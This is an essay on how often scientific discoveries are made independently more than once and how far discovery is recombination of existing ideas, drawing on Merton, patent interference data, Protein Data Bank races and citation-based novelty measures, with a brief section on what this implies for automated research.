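# How much scientific discovery is recombination, and what that means for the risks of automated research

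## Two accounts of where discoveries come from

In the late seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each invented calculus, the mathematics of continuous change. Newton had his version several years earlier, but Leibniz published first, and each accused the other of plagiarism. The general view today, according to *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999), is that they worked independently. Sociologists of science use the term "multiple" for a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. A "singleton" is a discovery that only one person or group made, as far as the record shows.

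Multiples have long served as evidence in a debate about where new ideas come from. On one account, discoveries are "in the air" once their ingredients exist, and anyone with the right background can see them. Most invention is then recombination, the joining of ideas, methods or components that already exist, and if one person does not join them, another soon will. On the other account, important discoveries require an exceptional mind and depend on rare insight, a step that few or no other competent searchers would have taken with the same knowledge within decades. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy describes this as an old divide in the study of innovation and explains that, on the first account, science would have some redundancy built in, so relativity would have arrived even if Einstein had died in childhood.

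The best-known evidence for the first account is a list of 148 discoveries and inventions, each made by more than one person, that the American sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas published in 1922. The physicist Peebles notes in *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) that they collected the examples from histories of fields ranging from astronomy and mathematics to psychology and practical invention. It lists four discoverers of sunspots in 1611, two of Neptune in 1845, five of the conservation of energy between 1843 and 1847, and two inventors of the telephone in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray.

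Ogburn and Thomas attributed the rise in the number of inventions over time to the growing stock of things to invent with. They did not deny that inventors are more able than most people, but if the spread of native ability in a population stays much the same from one century to the next, ability can't explain the rise. They thought that once the boat and the steam engine existed, somebody was very likely to combine them into a steamboat.

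The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Its compilers admitted that the people named under one entry had not always done equally complete work. Some entries also group people from different eras. Archimedes and Simon Stevin, for example, are both listed for the principle of hydrostatics, though they lived some eighteen centuries apart. Such a repeat shows that two people could reach the same result, but it hardly shows that the knowledge of the time had made the result likely to be found. Clancy's more basic objection is that a list of repeated discoveries proves only that repeats are possible, and that we can't tell how common they are without also surveying the discoveries nobody repeated.

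A shared intellectual climate does not explain every multiple discovery. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in formulas for adding powers of whole numbers, appeared in a posthumous work by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in another by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, considers this one of the most striking cases on record because the two mathematical cultures had so little contact. Both men were probably working on the same old problem and knew enough algebra to attack it.

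### Merton's argument that singletons are interrupted multiples

In his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist of science Robert K. Merton held that every discovery is in principle a multiple, and that singletons are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Earlier writers had mostly thought multiples were what needed explaining. Merton explained singletons mainly by publication. Once a result appears in print, rivals who were on their way to it learn that they have been scooped and stop, so the record shows one discoverer where there would have been two or three if the news had spread more slowly.

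Merton's best evidence came from discoveries that stayed unknown until other people made them again. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many of these at his death. Merton also argued that it would be strange for scientists to worry so much about priority if nobody else were close behind, which Brooke, in the *London Review of Books*, counts among his more plausible arguments. The history of Merton's idea fits the same pattern. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had noticed multiples and drawn much the same conclusion.

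Merton still believed in scientific genius, and he thought the choice between a theory of heroes and a theory of social forces was a false one. In his view, other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken "a considerable array of other scientists" to make them all. Without the genius, the discoveries would come later and piecemeal. This shifts attention to the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a discovery would have come without its actual discoverer. A delay of six months and a delay of sixty years both fit the claim that the discovery would have come eventually, but they are very different for most practical purposes.

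That elasticity also makes the thesis hard to refute. Its defenders can count a discovery with two discoverers as support and explain one with a single discoverer as a multiple that publication cut short. Merton seems to have recognised the difficulty, since Whitty quotes him calling the idea an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". Ogburn had reasoned similarly about the wheel. He believed that it had appeared in only one place and could not say why, but he suggested that a fuller account of the cultural conditions would explain it, a reply that is always open to a defender of the theory.

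The discovery of X-rays can be used to support either account. By 1895 many physicists were working with Crookes tubes, glass vessels in which an electric current passes through very thin gas. William Crookes, who invented the tube, had noticed that photographic plates left near one became fogged, and he complained to the manufacturer that the plates were defective. Two men in Pennsylvania had made an X-ray picture about six years before Wilhelm Röntgen did, and had filed it away. Ione reports that some writers conclude from this that the discovery was inevitable, while others conclude that it needed Röntgen, because he was the one who stopped to investigate. The near misses show that several capable people had the apparatus and had even made the observation without following it up, though Röntgen's discovery came only about six years after the Pennsylvania picture.

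Better evidence against Merton would be a discovery that nobody made for decades, although many capable people had the ingredients and a reason to look. A result that someone kept secret and nobody rediscovered would be equally good evidence.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citation records instead, from a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They picked out 12,564 heavily cited papers that later authors tended to cite without also citing the earlier work behind them, which they read as a sign that the new paper had displaced the old. Where several such papers had displaced the same predecessor, they counted a multiple. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and that Merton was right. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and only one of the two examples they give involves independent work. Alonzo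 Church and Alan Turing independently reached equivalent results about the limits of computation, in 1936 and 1937. James Watson and Francis Crick, whom they pair with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling for the structure of DNA in 1953, had seen X-ray data from Franklin's work before they finished their model. The number of multiples therefore depends a good deal on how strictly one reads "same" and "independent".

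### Composition, accessibility and search cost

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three questions, even though answering one does not settle the others. The first is about composition, or whether the discovery consisted of parts that already existed. The second is about accessibility, or whether many searchers could have made it soon, given what people already knew and the tools they had. The third is about search effort, or how much work it took to find the right combination and test it.

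A discovery's composition tells us least about whether it was due, because nearly all discoveries have familiar ingredients. The telegraph joined batteries, coils and circuits that electricians already knew, and even its code and sounding device had forerunners in the alphabet and the electric bell. Only the combination and its use were new. The clearest exceptions are observations of something unknown in nature, such as Röntgen's rays, although he too used existing apparatus.

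How accessible a discovery is depends heavily on how many people are looking for it. Merton was more careful about this in 1963 than his reputation suggests. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified", because historians know who succeeded but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. Nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funding agencies cut "wasteful duplication" down to one or two grants per problem, they may lose the discovery.

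Suppose that each searcher independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain discovery within ten years. With *n* searchers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten searchers, 63 per cent for a hundred and over 99 per cent for five hundred. The discovery becomes nearly certain even though it is no easier for any one searcher. With a hundred searchers, 58 per cent of successes would have only one discoverer by chance, even if publication never stopped others from making the same discovery. A single recorded discoverer is therefore not in itself a sign of rare insight. Here, a discovery requires rare insight if each searcher's chance is so small that no realistic number of searchers can make up for it.

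The set of people who can search also changes, sometimes quickly. Whitty describes mathematical results that followed an "unlocking idea". In 2005 Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım broke a stalemate of almost twenty years over the gaps between prime numbers, and in 2013 Zhang and Maynard independently made further advances. Difficult techniques tend to shrink the set instead. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson, and separately Fisk, put forward the same conjecture about colouring graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Whitty remarks that anyone at the front of the field might have done so. The proof came only in 1998, in Tom Fowler's doctoral thesis, which used a difficult method that other mathematicians could read about but only a small and well-coordinated group had mastered. Whitty judges that the chance of a second proof in the same year was very remote.

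Pure recombination can still be hard because there may be too many combinations to search. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer considers recipes that mix four of about a hundred chemical elements. The proportions are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the smallest is always 1, so that doubling every quantity does not count as a new recipe. That gives 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 sets of proportions for any four elements. Romer rounds this to 3,500 and multiplies it by 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 to get about 330 billion recipes, but this counts each recipe 24 times, once for each order of the four elements. Without the repeats, there are 3.9 million choices of elements and about 13.5 billion recipes. Testing a thousand a day would take about 37,000 years, even without varying temperature and pressure.

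Every recipe on that list is a recombination of known parts, and hardly any of them is worth having. One exception is a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, which carries electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than any earlier material. Physicists found it in 1987 by following a clue rather than working down a list. A year earlier, others had found the same property, at lower temperatures, in a related compound that contained lanthanum, and the obvious next move was to swap the lanthanum for something similar. The parts were the same as before, but the clue narrowed the search from billions of recipes to few enough that any laboratory with a furnace and the right instruments could make the discovery. Testing also takes time. A ceramic takes days to make and measure, whereas a new drug takes years of trials however quickly someone thinks of it.

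### Why the answer matters for automated research

Automated research, in which AI systems propose, carry out or check most of the work, adds many searchers at low cost. If important discoveries are mostly accessible, machines that search widely should bring them sooner, and keeping a dangerous result secret should delay others only briefly, because somebody else will soon find it. If important discoveries depend on rare insight, more searchers of ordinary ability add little, and a result may stay secret for decades. These hypotheses need testing, and may both be too simple. A thousand copies of one AI system are not a thousand independent searchers if they all overlook the same things. An AI system might also supply the rare insight itself, in which case the scarcity of such insight among human scientists would not protect anyone from dangerous discoveries. And where testing is the slow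 part, a machine that only proposes ideas faster will mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

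## How often the same discovery is made twice

Lists of famous multiple discoveries, such as Ogburn and Thomas's, cannot show how often discoveries are made more than once, because they leave out those made only once. Their 148 cases would be about a third of all discoveries if the total were 450, but only one in ten thousand if it were 1.5 million. Merton's larger collection, which had 261 cases by 1961, has the same problem. Both also over-represent famous discoveries, since historians search harder for rival inventors of the telephone than of a valve.

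A count also needs a rule for deciding when two discoveries are the same. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, notes that scholars have argued about this since the 1922 list, and that nobody had published another large list. More recent attempts start from a defined population, such as the patents of one country, and count the repeats within it. Their results range from about one in 5,000 to more than one in three, largely because the researchers counted different things.

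### Counts in science

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether another scientist had ever published their discovery first. More than 60 per cent said yes, according to Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), and about a third worried that it would happen to their current work. Clancy adds that 16 per cent had been beaten more than once, and that 1.2 per cent had already been beaten on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. A scientist who ran that risk on 40 projects would have a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once, which roughly matches the share who said they had been. All these figures depend on the scientists' own judgement of whether a rival's paper reported the same discovery.

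Structural biology allows a stricter count. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish. The archive usually keeps the deposit confidential for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, counted a race whenever a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public, so that neither could have copied the other's deposit. For 1999 to 2017 they found 1,611 races, which involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5 per cent. Any given project had a 2.9 per cent chance of being scooped by a rival.

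Teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, raced to determine the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden did, in March 2013, and published first. The Leiden team wrote that Irvine's arrangement of the two proteins was "essentially identical with ours".

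The 2.9 per cent figure probably understates how often people duplicate each other's work. It leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything and races that ended in a near tie. The total of 67,297 also includes many follow-up projects on proteins much like ones that others had already solved. When Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, they put the risk of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent. The survey question described a very promising project, and in a comparable subsample, built around papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, the measured risk was 8.1 per cent. Either the biologists were too pessimistic or they were counting looser kinds of overlap.

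Two other counts rely on the text and citations of papers, and they are harder to interpret. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) searched 6,456 papers for technical words new to evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to disease. By Clancy's account, 3,488 new words entered the field between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. In 197 cases (5.6 per cent), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible, because some of those papers had the same author.

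Painter and colleagues examined five words that recurred in every later year. They judged that 19 of the 22 papers that introduced these words were independent, with no shared authors and no citations to one another. But a shared word is weak evidence of a shared discovery. The five papers that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009, for example, included one on developing rat lungs and one on metabolic disease in Samoa.

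When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to share out the credit by citing the two papers side by side. Bikard used an automated search of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find 10,927 pairs of papers cited this way. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the dataset includes four measures of how similar the papers in each pair are, so users can set their own threshold for calling them twins.

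PubMed held 29.3 million papers, so the search found fewer than four pairs for every 10,000. But it could find a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full text. Clancy could not establish how many papers met those conditions. The rate would be nearly four pairs per hundred eligible papers if one in a hundred did, and fewer than one per thousand if half did. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses races in which the winner took nearly all the citations or the loser never published.

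### Counts of patents and major inventions

Until March 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had filed first. When independent applicants claimed the same invention at about the same time, three patent office judges held a proceeding called an interference, examining dated laboratory notebooks and other evidence to decide who had priority. *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020) covers the cases that ended between 1998 and 2014, which produced 1,329 decisions. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million patents from roughly the same period. Even if every decision involved independent invention, that is only about 0.02 per cent of the patents.

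An interference required matching claims in applications that were pending at nearly the same time. The count therefore omits anyone who would have reached the invention three years later, and anyone who dropped the work after hearing of a rival. Ganguli and colleagues also found that the rivals in an interference lived near each other 1.4 to 4.0 times as often as comparable pairs of inventors in the same field. The ideas that lead to an invention may therefore circulate much more in one city than elsewhere.

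Clancy made a second estimate from rejected patent applications, which can reveal reinventions made years after the original. Of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later cited about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting a newer application as not novel. Many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of such rejections caused the application to fail, so up to 8 per cent of patents were reinvented within about a decade, or up to 0.8 per cent a year. Clancy puts little weight on the figure because some later applicants may have adapted a patent they had read, and others who could have reinvented it may have found the patent in a search and stopped.

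The rate is far higher among major inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found parallel efforts for 105 of them (55 per cent), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38 per cent). Seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The share varied little between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions, and he saw no clear trend over the 170 years.

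Potter's definition is generous and does not require the efforts to be simultaneous. The 105 include workable ideas that nobody built, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a device resembling the transistor, which almost certainly could not have been made with the materials of the time. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the process for vulcanising rubber that Thomas Hancock worked out from a sample of Charles Goodyear's product, but he often had to rely on the existing literature to judge whether two inventors were independent. Even with this generous definition, his result falls short of Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show "almost all of them" to have had two or more inventors at nearly the same time.

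### From a yearly risk to a delay

Clancy estimates how much later a discovery would have been made without its discoverer, which none of these counts measures directly. The method is to turn the risk of losing a race into a yearly rate. If someone abandons an idea, and in each later year there is the same chance *p* that another person publishes it, the chance that it is still unpublished after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 per cent, the chance after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. At 3 per cent, it is 54 per cent.

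At a yearly chance of discovery of 2.5 per cent, a typical result is more likely than not to stay undiscovered for two decades, and the median wait is just over 27 years. For important work, Clancy uses a yearly chance of 10 per cent as an illustration, not a measurement. At that rate, the chance that a result stays undiscovered for two decades drops to 12 per cent, and the median wait is under seven years.

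The calculation depends heavily on the period over which a scientist runs the 2 to 3 per cent risk. Clancy assumes a year. If a project takes two years, the yearly risk is half as large, and the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. The protein data imply a higher yearly risk, because the 2.9 per cent covers only the few months between deposit and release. If that period is four months, the risk is about 8.5 per cent a year, and the chance that a structure remains unsolved after 20 years is 17 per cent.

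That figure may overstate the chance of rediscovery. Rival teams often start when the same new technique or clue becomes available, so they tend to finish close together. The yearly chance could fall once those teams have moved on, but it could also rise as researchers make related discoveries. Clancy acknowledges both possibilities, and no evidence settles which is more common.

An average rate of rediscovery is also a poor guide to any particular discovery, especially to the few that matter most. Suppose nobody else is searching for 90 per cent of ideas, and each of the rest has a 25 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year. The average chance is then 2.5 per cent a year. If every idea had that average chance, 60 per cent would still not have been rediscovered after 20 years. In this example, 90 per cent would still not have been rediscovered, but almost all of the other 10 per cent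 would have been.

### The Poisson model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton treated the number of discoverers per idea as a matter of chance and described it with the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events. If ideas have *μ* discoverers on average, the share with exactly *k* discoverers is *μ*ᵏ exp(−*μ*)/*k*!. Ideas with no discoverers remain unknown. Among the rest, the share of multiples is 1 − *μ*/(exp(*μ*) − 1).

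| Mean discoverers per idea | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples as a share of ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

The earlier example of a hundred searchers, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a mean of about 1 discovery per idea, so 42 per cent of the ideas found would be multiples. Potter's 38 per cent would correspond to a mean of about 0.9. A rate of 2.5 per cent, closer to the counts of scientific papers, implies a mean near 0.05, so 19 out of 20 possible ideas would never be found.

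That last inference depends on assumptions that are plainly false in some cases. The model gives every idea the same mean, although some problems attract many researchers and others none. It treats searchers as independent, although they read the same journals and copy one another's choice of subject. It also assumes that they keep searching after someone else has succeeded, although most people stop once they see the result published.

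Publication alone can greatly reduce the recorded rate of multiple discovery. If an idea would have an average of one discoverer in 20 years, and all rivals stop a year after the first success, the chance that a second person makes the discovery within that year is about 5 per cent. If nobody had published, the same searchers would have produced multiples in 42 per cent of cases over the 20 years. A low recorded rate may therefore mean that hardly anyone could have found the ideas, or that many people would have found them if they had not read about them first. Merton's argument about singletons relies on the second possibility, and counts of near-simultaneous discovery cannot rule it out.

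A change in patent law gives some idea of how many people stop. In 2000 the US patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing. Previously it had kept them private until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues, whose research Clancy describes, compared applicants before and after the change and found that early disclosure led to 5 to 15 per cent fewer applications that overlapped with pending ones. Most of the overlap remained, either because applicants had not found the earlier filing or because they thought they could get round it.

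### Promising problems attract more searchers

Definitions alone can't explain the gap between 0.02 per cent of patents and 38 per cent of major inventions. Part of the explanation is that people crowd into problems they expect to be important. In a companion study, Hill and Stein estimated the reward for solving each protein structure from what scientists could have known before they started. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, the predictors included the type of protein, the organism and earlier related papers, and the structures with the highest expected reward drew the most teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group, according to Clancy.

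The predictions use only earlier information, so publicity from the race cannot explain the result. Citations counted afterwards show the same pattern. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on structures that were the subject of a race received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. *Competition in Science* had already found that scientists whose work others often cited were more likely to have a rival publish a discovery before them, and Clancy notes that this held after allowing for how much each scientist had published. Patents that block later applications also tend to be more valuable, as measured by citations, lawsuits or owners' willingness to pay renewal fees.

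The evidence supports a higher rate of duplication for important discoveries but doesn't establish how high. Potter's sample covers inventions that turned out to matter, with no limit on how far apart in time the rival efforts could be, so it can't be used to calculate a yearly chance of duplication. The 8.1 per cent rate among leading protein papers covers only a few months, in a field where the next problem is unusually easy to identify because biologists, unlike theorists, can look up what is missing, in their case proteins with no known structure.

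### When communities lose contact

Wars and closed borders provide a more direct test, because they keep news of a discovery from people who might otherwise make it. In the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences largely stopped. The economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018, summarised by Clancy) found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. They also compared the papers' titles. Before 1914, titles were about as similar to those of the closest work from the future enemy as to those of the closest work from home. During the war, the two sides' titles grew less alike each year, and afterwards the divergence stopped but did not fully reverse.

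The two sides' research topics diverged, which one might not expect if most research simply followed from what everyone already knew. But a title shows a paper's subject, not its findings, and a government at war changes what its scientists study, whether or not they still receive mail from the other side. Four years is also short compared with the delays at issue.

The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), as Clancy reports, describe how Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s onwards that produced important work on probability and, through his student Vladimir Arnold, on geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these subfields than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might have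 known how to solve it. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers also rose sharply.

These gaps lasted for decades in a field with many able people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone soon makes any discovery within reach. The effect on mathematics as a whole is less clear. Neither the number of papers nor the citations to them changed much after the Soviet Union collapsed. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may have reached the West anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently. To separate the two explanations, Clancy proposes checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart.

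### Importance seen beforehand and importance seen afterwards

Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of science and technology is fairly secure against the loss of any one person, but the branches and twigs are not. When researchers can see in advance that a result would be important, many try for it, so if the first team fails, another is likely to succeed. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people are looking for them, so if one scientist changes subject, the discovery can be delayed for a very long time, even if much later work would have depended on it.

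Potter doubts that this is much of a danger for technology. His list includes both inventions that people wanted at the time, such as the miner's safety lamp, and discoveries whose uses appeared later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. But he did not count the two kinds separately, because it is hard to judge what people expected of an invention before it existed, and he regards his result as weak evidence on this point. The list also contains only things invented by 1970, so it leaves out any idea that nobody was looking for or came across by accident.

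## What papers and patents show about recombination

Counts of repeated discovery show how many people reached a result, but not which existing ideas they used. To study this, researchers treat each paper or patent as a set of parts and check whether anyone had combined those parts before. For papers, the parts are usually the journals in the reference list. For patents, they are the codes examiners use to classify technologies. Both papers and patents suggest that new work consists mostly of old parts, but they are much weaker evidence on whether combining those parts was obvious.

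### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi and colleagues (2013) developed the best-known measure of recombination in papers. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, they analysed 17.9 million articles in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles and their references. They treated each journal as an area of knowledge, so a paper that cites articles in two journals combines two areas. The database's 15,613 journals form about 122 million possible pairs.

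Some pairs are common only because both journals are large. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received. They then compared each pair's real count with its shuffled counts. *Displacing Science* (2024) gives the formula as *z* = (obs − exp)/*σ*, where obs is the real count, exp is the count expected by chance and *σ* is the standard deviation across the shuffles. A positive score means the pair is conventional, and a negative score means it is unusual. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

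Suppose a paper from the 1990s cites five articles, each in a different journal, which gives ten pairs of journals. One pair occurs 60 times in that year's papers but 150 times on average in the shuffled versions, with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is (60 − 150)/5 = −18. Another pair occurs 700 times against an expected 50, with the same standard deviation, and scores 130. If the ten scores are −18, −4, 30, 75, 110, 130, 160, 210, 260 and 340, the median is 120. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median above 99.5, so this paper counts as highly conventional. But its tenth percentile lies between the two lowest scores, which are both below zero, so it also contains some unusual pairs.

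Papers with that mixture did best. Uzzi and colleagues defined a hit as a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations after eight years, and found these rates for papers published between 1990 and 2000:

| Hits per 100 papers | Tenth percentile below zero | Tenth percentile above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Median score in the upper half | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Median score in the lower half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The pattern held in other decades and across most of science. The tenth percentile was negative for 49.7 per cent of papers with three or more authors and 36.1 per cent of papers with one author, which fits the idea that collaborators bring different ingredients.

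*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), which reuses the method, points out that half of all papers are highly conventional by construction. Only 2.67 per cent of papers in the 1990s had a median below zero, so even the lower half contains few papers built mainly from unusual pairs. The table therefore compares degrees of conventionality.

### Surprising combinations and outsiders

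A rare pair can still be an obvious next step if a field has been moving towards it for years. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, therefore compared published work with a forecast instead of with chance. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For each paper, they separated contents (keywords for its subject and methods) from contexts (the journals it cited). For patents, they used narrow and broad technology classes.

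Their model learns from earlier work which items tend to occur together, and predicts that researchers will next combine items that are close to one another and already popular. For a set of items *h*, the expected number of works is

*λ*ₕ = (Σ_d Π_i *θ*_id) × Π_i *r*_i

where *i* runs over the items in the set, *θ*_id is the probability that item *i* belongs to dimension *d* (roughly, a field), and *r*_i is the item's popularity. The lower the expected number, the more surprising the combination.

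Given one real combination of contents and one random one, the model picked out the real one at least 95 per cent of the time in all three collections. This supports the view that most research stays close to what people already know. But random sets of keywords are mostly nonsense, so rejecting them is much easier than finding the next discovery. Suppose 100 out of 100 million possible combinations are worth publishing. A test that accepted 95 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the rest would leave 95 good combinations among about 5 million bad ones.

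The surprising work that did get published was unusually successful. Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10 per cent by citations for its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely, and those with both were about five times as likely. Nobel-winning papers, however, had surprising contents but less surprising contexts than average. One of the most cited papers ever, on a computer method for searching protein and DNA databases, dealt with ordinary biology but drew on a novel mix of fields. It was in the 97th percentile for surprising contexts but only the 15th for contents.

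Shi and Evans also looked at who wrote the surprising papers. The best predictor of a hit was the distance between the authors' usual fields and the journal they published in, which mattered more than a varied career or a mixed team. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Distance made no significant difference for patents. The result for papers complicates the idea that discovery depends on rare insight, because a method that nobody inside a field would think of may be routine to someone from another field. Such a discovery can go unmade for a long time because few people know both halves, even though neither is difficult.

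These success rates leave out the visitors whose papers no journal accepted, as Shi and Evans acknowledge. Unfamiliar combinations probably also fail more often. In *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (2001), Fleming found that experimenting with new components and new combinations produces inventions that are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness. The variability can matter more than the average. Suppose the usefulness of familiar combinations follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while unfamiliar ones have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. About 1 per cent of the unfamiliar inventions would score above 16, against 0.13 per cent of the familiar ones. Far more of the unfamiliar inventions would also score below 4, so trying unfamiliar combinations suits people who can discard many failures.

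### Two centuries of patents

Patents give a longer record, and US patent examiners have already labeled each one with one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010. If an early patent carries codes A and B, a later one with both codes reuses an old combination. The first patent with A and C makes a new combination, and if no earlier patent carried C, it also introduces a new component.

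About 40 per cent of patents reused an old combination and 60 per cent made a new one, and these shares stayed nearly constant for almost two centuries. New components have been scarce since the late nineteenth century. Inventors had used about 150,000 codes by then, and the total is now only about 161,000. Shi and Evans studied 6.5 million patents from recent decades alone, so even if each of the roughly 11,000 later codes had first appeared on a different patent, fewer than two patents in a thousand since then would have introduced one. *Sources of inventive novelty* compares the American codes with a second, more detailed classification and also finds that previously unseen technologies are very rare.

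The 60 per cent figure has stayed constant, but the kind of combination has changed. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes drew them all from one broad class. That share fell to about 30 per cent after the Second World War, then began rising around 1970 and returned to roughly half. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) describes an "explosion of novelty" in American patents and attributes it to industrial research laboratories, which brought skilled people from different specialities into teams. So people can produce more or less novel inventions from the same stock of components, depending on how they organise the search.

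Inventors will not run out of combinations. The 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs, plus larger sets, and inventors have used only a tiny fraction of these. They also don't choose combinations at random. Youn and colleagues calculate that random choice would lead two inventors to the same combination about once in 10,000 tries, but they observed 40 per cent reuse. As with Romer's recipes, the hard part is knowing which combinations to try.

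### Whether the measures find recombination by construction

The patent figures point to recombination, but the way examiners assign codes makes that result hard to avoid. Examiners describe an invention with existing codes if they can, and create a new code only when they recognise a new kind of technology. They then add the new code to any older patents that contained the technology. A new component that examiners have not yet recognised will therefore look like a combination of old ones. The low count of new components partly reflects how finely examiners divide technology.

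What counts as a component also depends on the level of description, so the same discovery can be a new component for engineers and a recombination for chemists. One patent code that Youn and colleagues mention covers measuring devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin (−243 °C). This counts as a single building block in the patent record, although a high-temperature superconductor such as the 1987 compound is itself a combination of familiar elements.

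Recombination can be defined so broadly that every conceivable discovery would count, but then the label can't be used to identify which discoveries were accessible. The review *Scientific Creativity* cites a study of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions that found a combination in every case. It counts even special relativity, because Einstein combined representations of various kinds.

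New components appear much more common when they are measured by new phrases. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, counted a paper as introducing something new if its title or abstract contained a phrase that had never appeared before and that at least one later paper reused. About 21 per cent of the papers in their sample met this test, compared with fewer than one patent in five hundred by the earlier measure. But the test is easy to pass, and *Unveiling Novelty Evolution in the field of Library and Information Science* (2026) warns that changes of terminology are often superficial. Neither figure estimates how often science produces a fundamentally new idea.

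Another weakness of reference lists is that they record what authors chose to show their readers. Uzzi and colleagues note that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in developing them. A measure based on the finished book would have missed the calculus, the most original ingredient. Modern authors also have reasons to look conventional. Shi and Evans found that scientists draw far more heavily on journals similar to the one they publish in than on distant ones, probably to satisfy reviewers.

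Even an honest and complete list of the ideas in a paper would not show how the paper combined them. Shi and Evans acknowledge that their keywords leave out a paper's "structural recipe". Two papers could have identical keywords and references even if one applied a standard method and the other proved a result that researchers had failed to prove for decades. According to *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), a paper can also introduce a new pair of concepts without citing an unusual pair of journals, or do the reverse.

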